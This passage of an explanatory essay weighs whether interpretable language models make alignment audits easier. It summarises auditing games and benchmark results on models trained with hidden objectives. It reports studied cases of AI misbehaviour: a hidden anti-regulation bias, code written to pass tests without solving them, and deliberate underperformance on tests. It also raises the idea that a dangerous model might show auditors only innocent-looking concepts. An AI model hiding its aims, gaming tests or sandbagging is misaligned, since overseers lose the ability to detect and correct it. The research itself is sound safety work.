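Researchers have made progress on understanding models' individual parts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a newer design whose neurons scored 0.866 on an automated test of interpretability, where chance is 0.5. An ordinary model with the same loss scored 0.605. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found reliable descriptions for roughly a quarter of the sparse models' high-impact weights, a higher rate than for their weights overall. But if a goal depended on 1,000 such weights, about 750 of them would still lack reliable descriptions. Researchers would also have to work out what the weights do together.

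### An aim that nobody thought to name

Steerling-8B's named concepts give auditors a starting point, but very few of them concern alignment, and there may be no named concept for a given aim. The pipeline briefing would probably activate "Russia", "natural gas" and "foreign policy", which anyone would expect in an honest briefing. Auditors might find the bias by comparing many briefings about different countries, but they would have to think of doing so.

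The model's unnamed concepts could help reveal its aims. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that people can easily find thousands of concepts the model was never explicitly trained to learn, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. So a concept can be useful without being on the original list. But these examples are all visible in a short piece of text, while an aim is a pattern in what a model does across many situations. Making room for more unnamed concepts may not help either. When Madsen and colleagues used five unnamed concepts for every named one instead of three, their interpretability measures didn't improve.

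Auditors who suspected that a concept was influencing a model's output would want to change the concept and see whether the output changed. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) compared four interpretable language models and found that changing concepts had the weakest effect in the one built like Steerling. One of the four was the paper's own design, so independent researchers should repeat the test. If the result holds, an auditor could suppress the right concept, see little change, and wrongly conclude that it didn't matter.

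Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates an audit of Steerling-8B. In one example, the model responds to a prompt with instructions for explosive devices, and Guide Labs identifies the concepts behind the output and suppresses them. This could help fix a known problem. But the audit starts from an obviously harmful output, so it doesn't show whether the concepts would help someone who didn't know what to look for.

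### How well do auditors do on ordinary models?

Researchers have tested that harder case on ordinary language models through auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden objective and other teams try to discover it. In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four teams found the objective.

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that won the same game 13% of the time, partly because it fixated on its early guesses. Running many copies and combining their findings raised this to 42%. In one run, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it confirmed by talking to the model. Anthropic found that these tools, along with searches of the training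 data, were key to winning.

*AuditBench* covers many more cases, with 14 hidden behaviours and 56 models. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a second model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
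| Conversation, plus changes to the model's internal values meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tool worked without looking inside the model. Interpretability tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. With those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. Success also depended heavily on how researchers had hidden the behaviour. Across all tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

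One audited model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Auditors who could only talk to it found this in 1 of 16 attempts, and those who could also see features extracted from its internal numerical values found it in 8. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. One extracted feature represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the auditors asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A model with built-in concepts might give auditors cleaner clues than these extracted features, but they would still have to work out what the clues meant.

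*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that deliberately underperform on tests. Auditors who could only talk to the models couldn't reliably identify them, so looking inside might be more valuable in such cases. The researchers later tried extracting features from two of the models, but still disagreed about how much this would have helped.

### A test nobody seems to have run

Researchers could test transparent design directly by hiding the same objective in a transparent model and an ordinary one, then checking whether auditors find it more often in the transparent model. No published study appears to have done this.

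The two models would need similar abilities, and the objective would have to affect their behaviour equally strongly. Some models should have no hidden objective, so that auditors can't appear successful by always reporting one. The people hiding the objective should be allowed to train the transparent model to display only innocent-looking concepts, since a dangerous system might learn to do the same. Some of the objectives should have no matching concept in the library.

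Four teams wouldn't be enough to show whether transparent models are easier to audit. If auditors succeeded 35% of the time on ordinary models and 50% on transparent ones, researchers would need about 170 independent audits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible with AI auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits per model with each set of tools, or 896 per set across their 56 models. However, repeated audits of the same model aren't fully independent.

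A simpler version could use Steerling-8B alone. Researchers would hide an objective in it and let only half the auditors see its concepts. This would avoid the need to find an equally capable ordinary model, and would show whether seeing the concepts helps auditors. It wouldn't show whether the design makes an objective easier or harder to hide.

Even a clear success would leave some doubt, because researchers usually plant these objectives with brief extra training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results with planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues add that such training changes only a small, readable part of a model, which may make the planted behaviour easier to find.

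A test based on the red-door maze could avoid this problem. Researchers could train transparent and ordinary agents only on mazes with red doors, without planting anything, and let auditors inspect the agents and watch them in those mazes. The auditors would then predict whether each agent will go to a blue door or a red vase, and the researchers could check the predictions by putting each agent in a maze with both.
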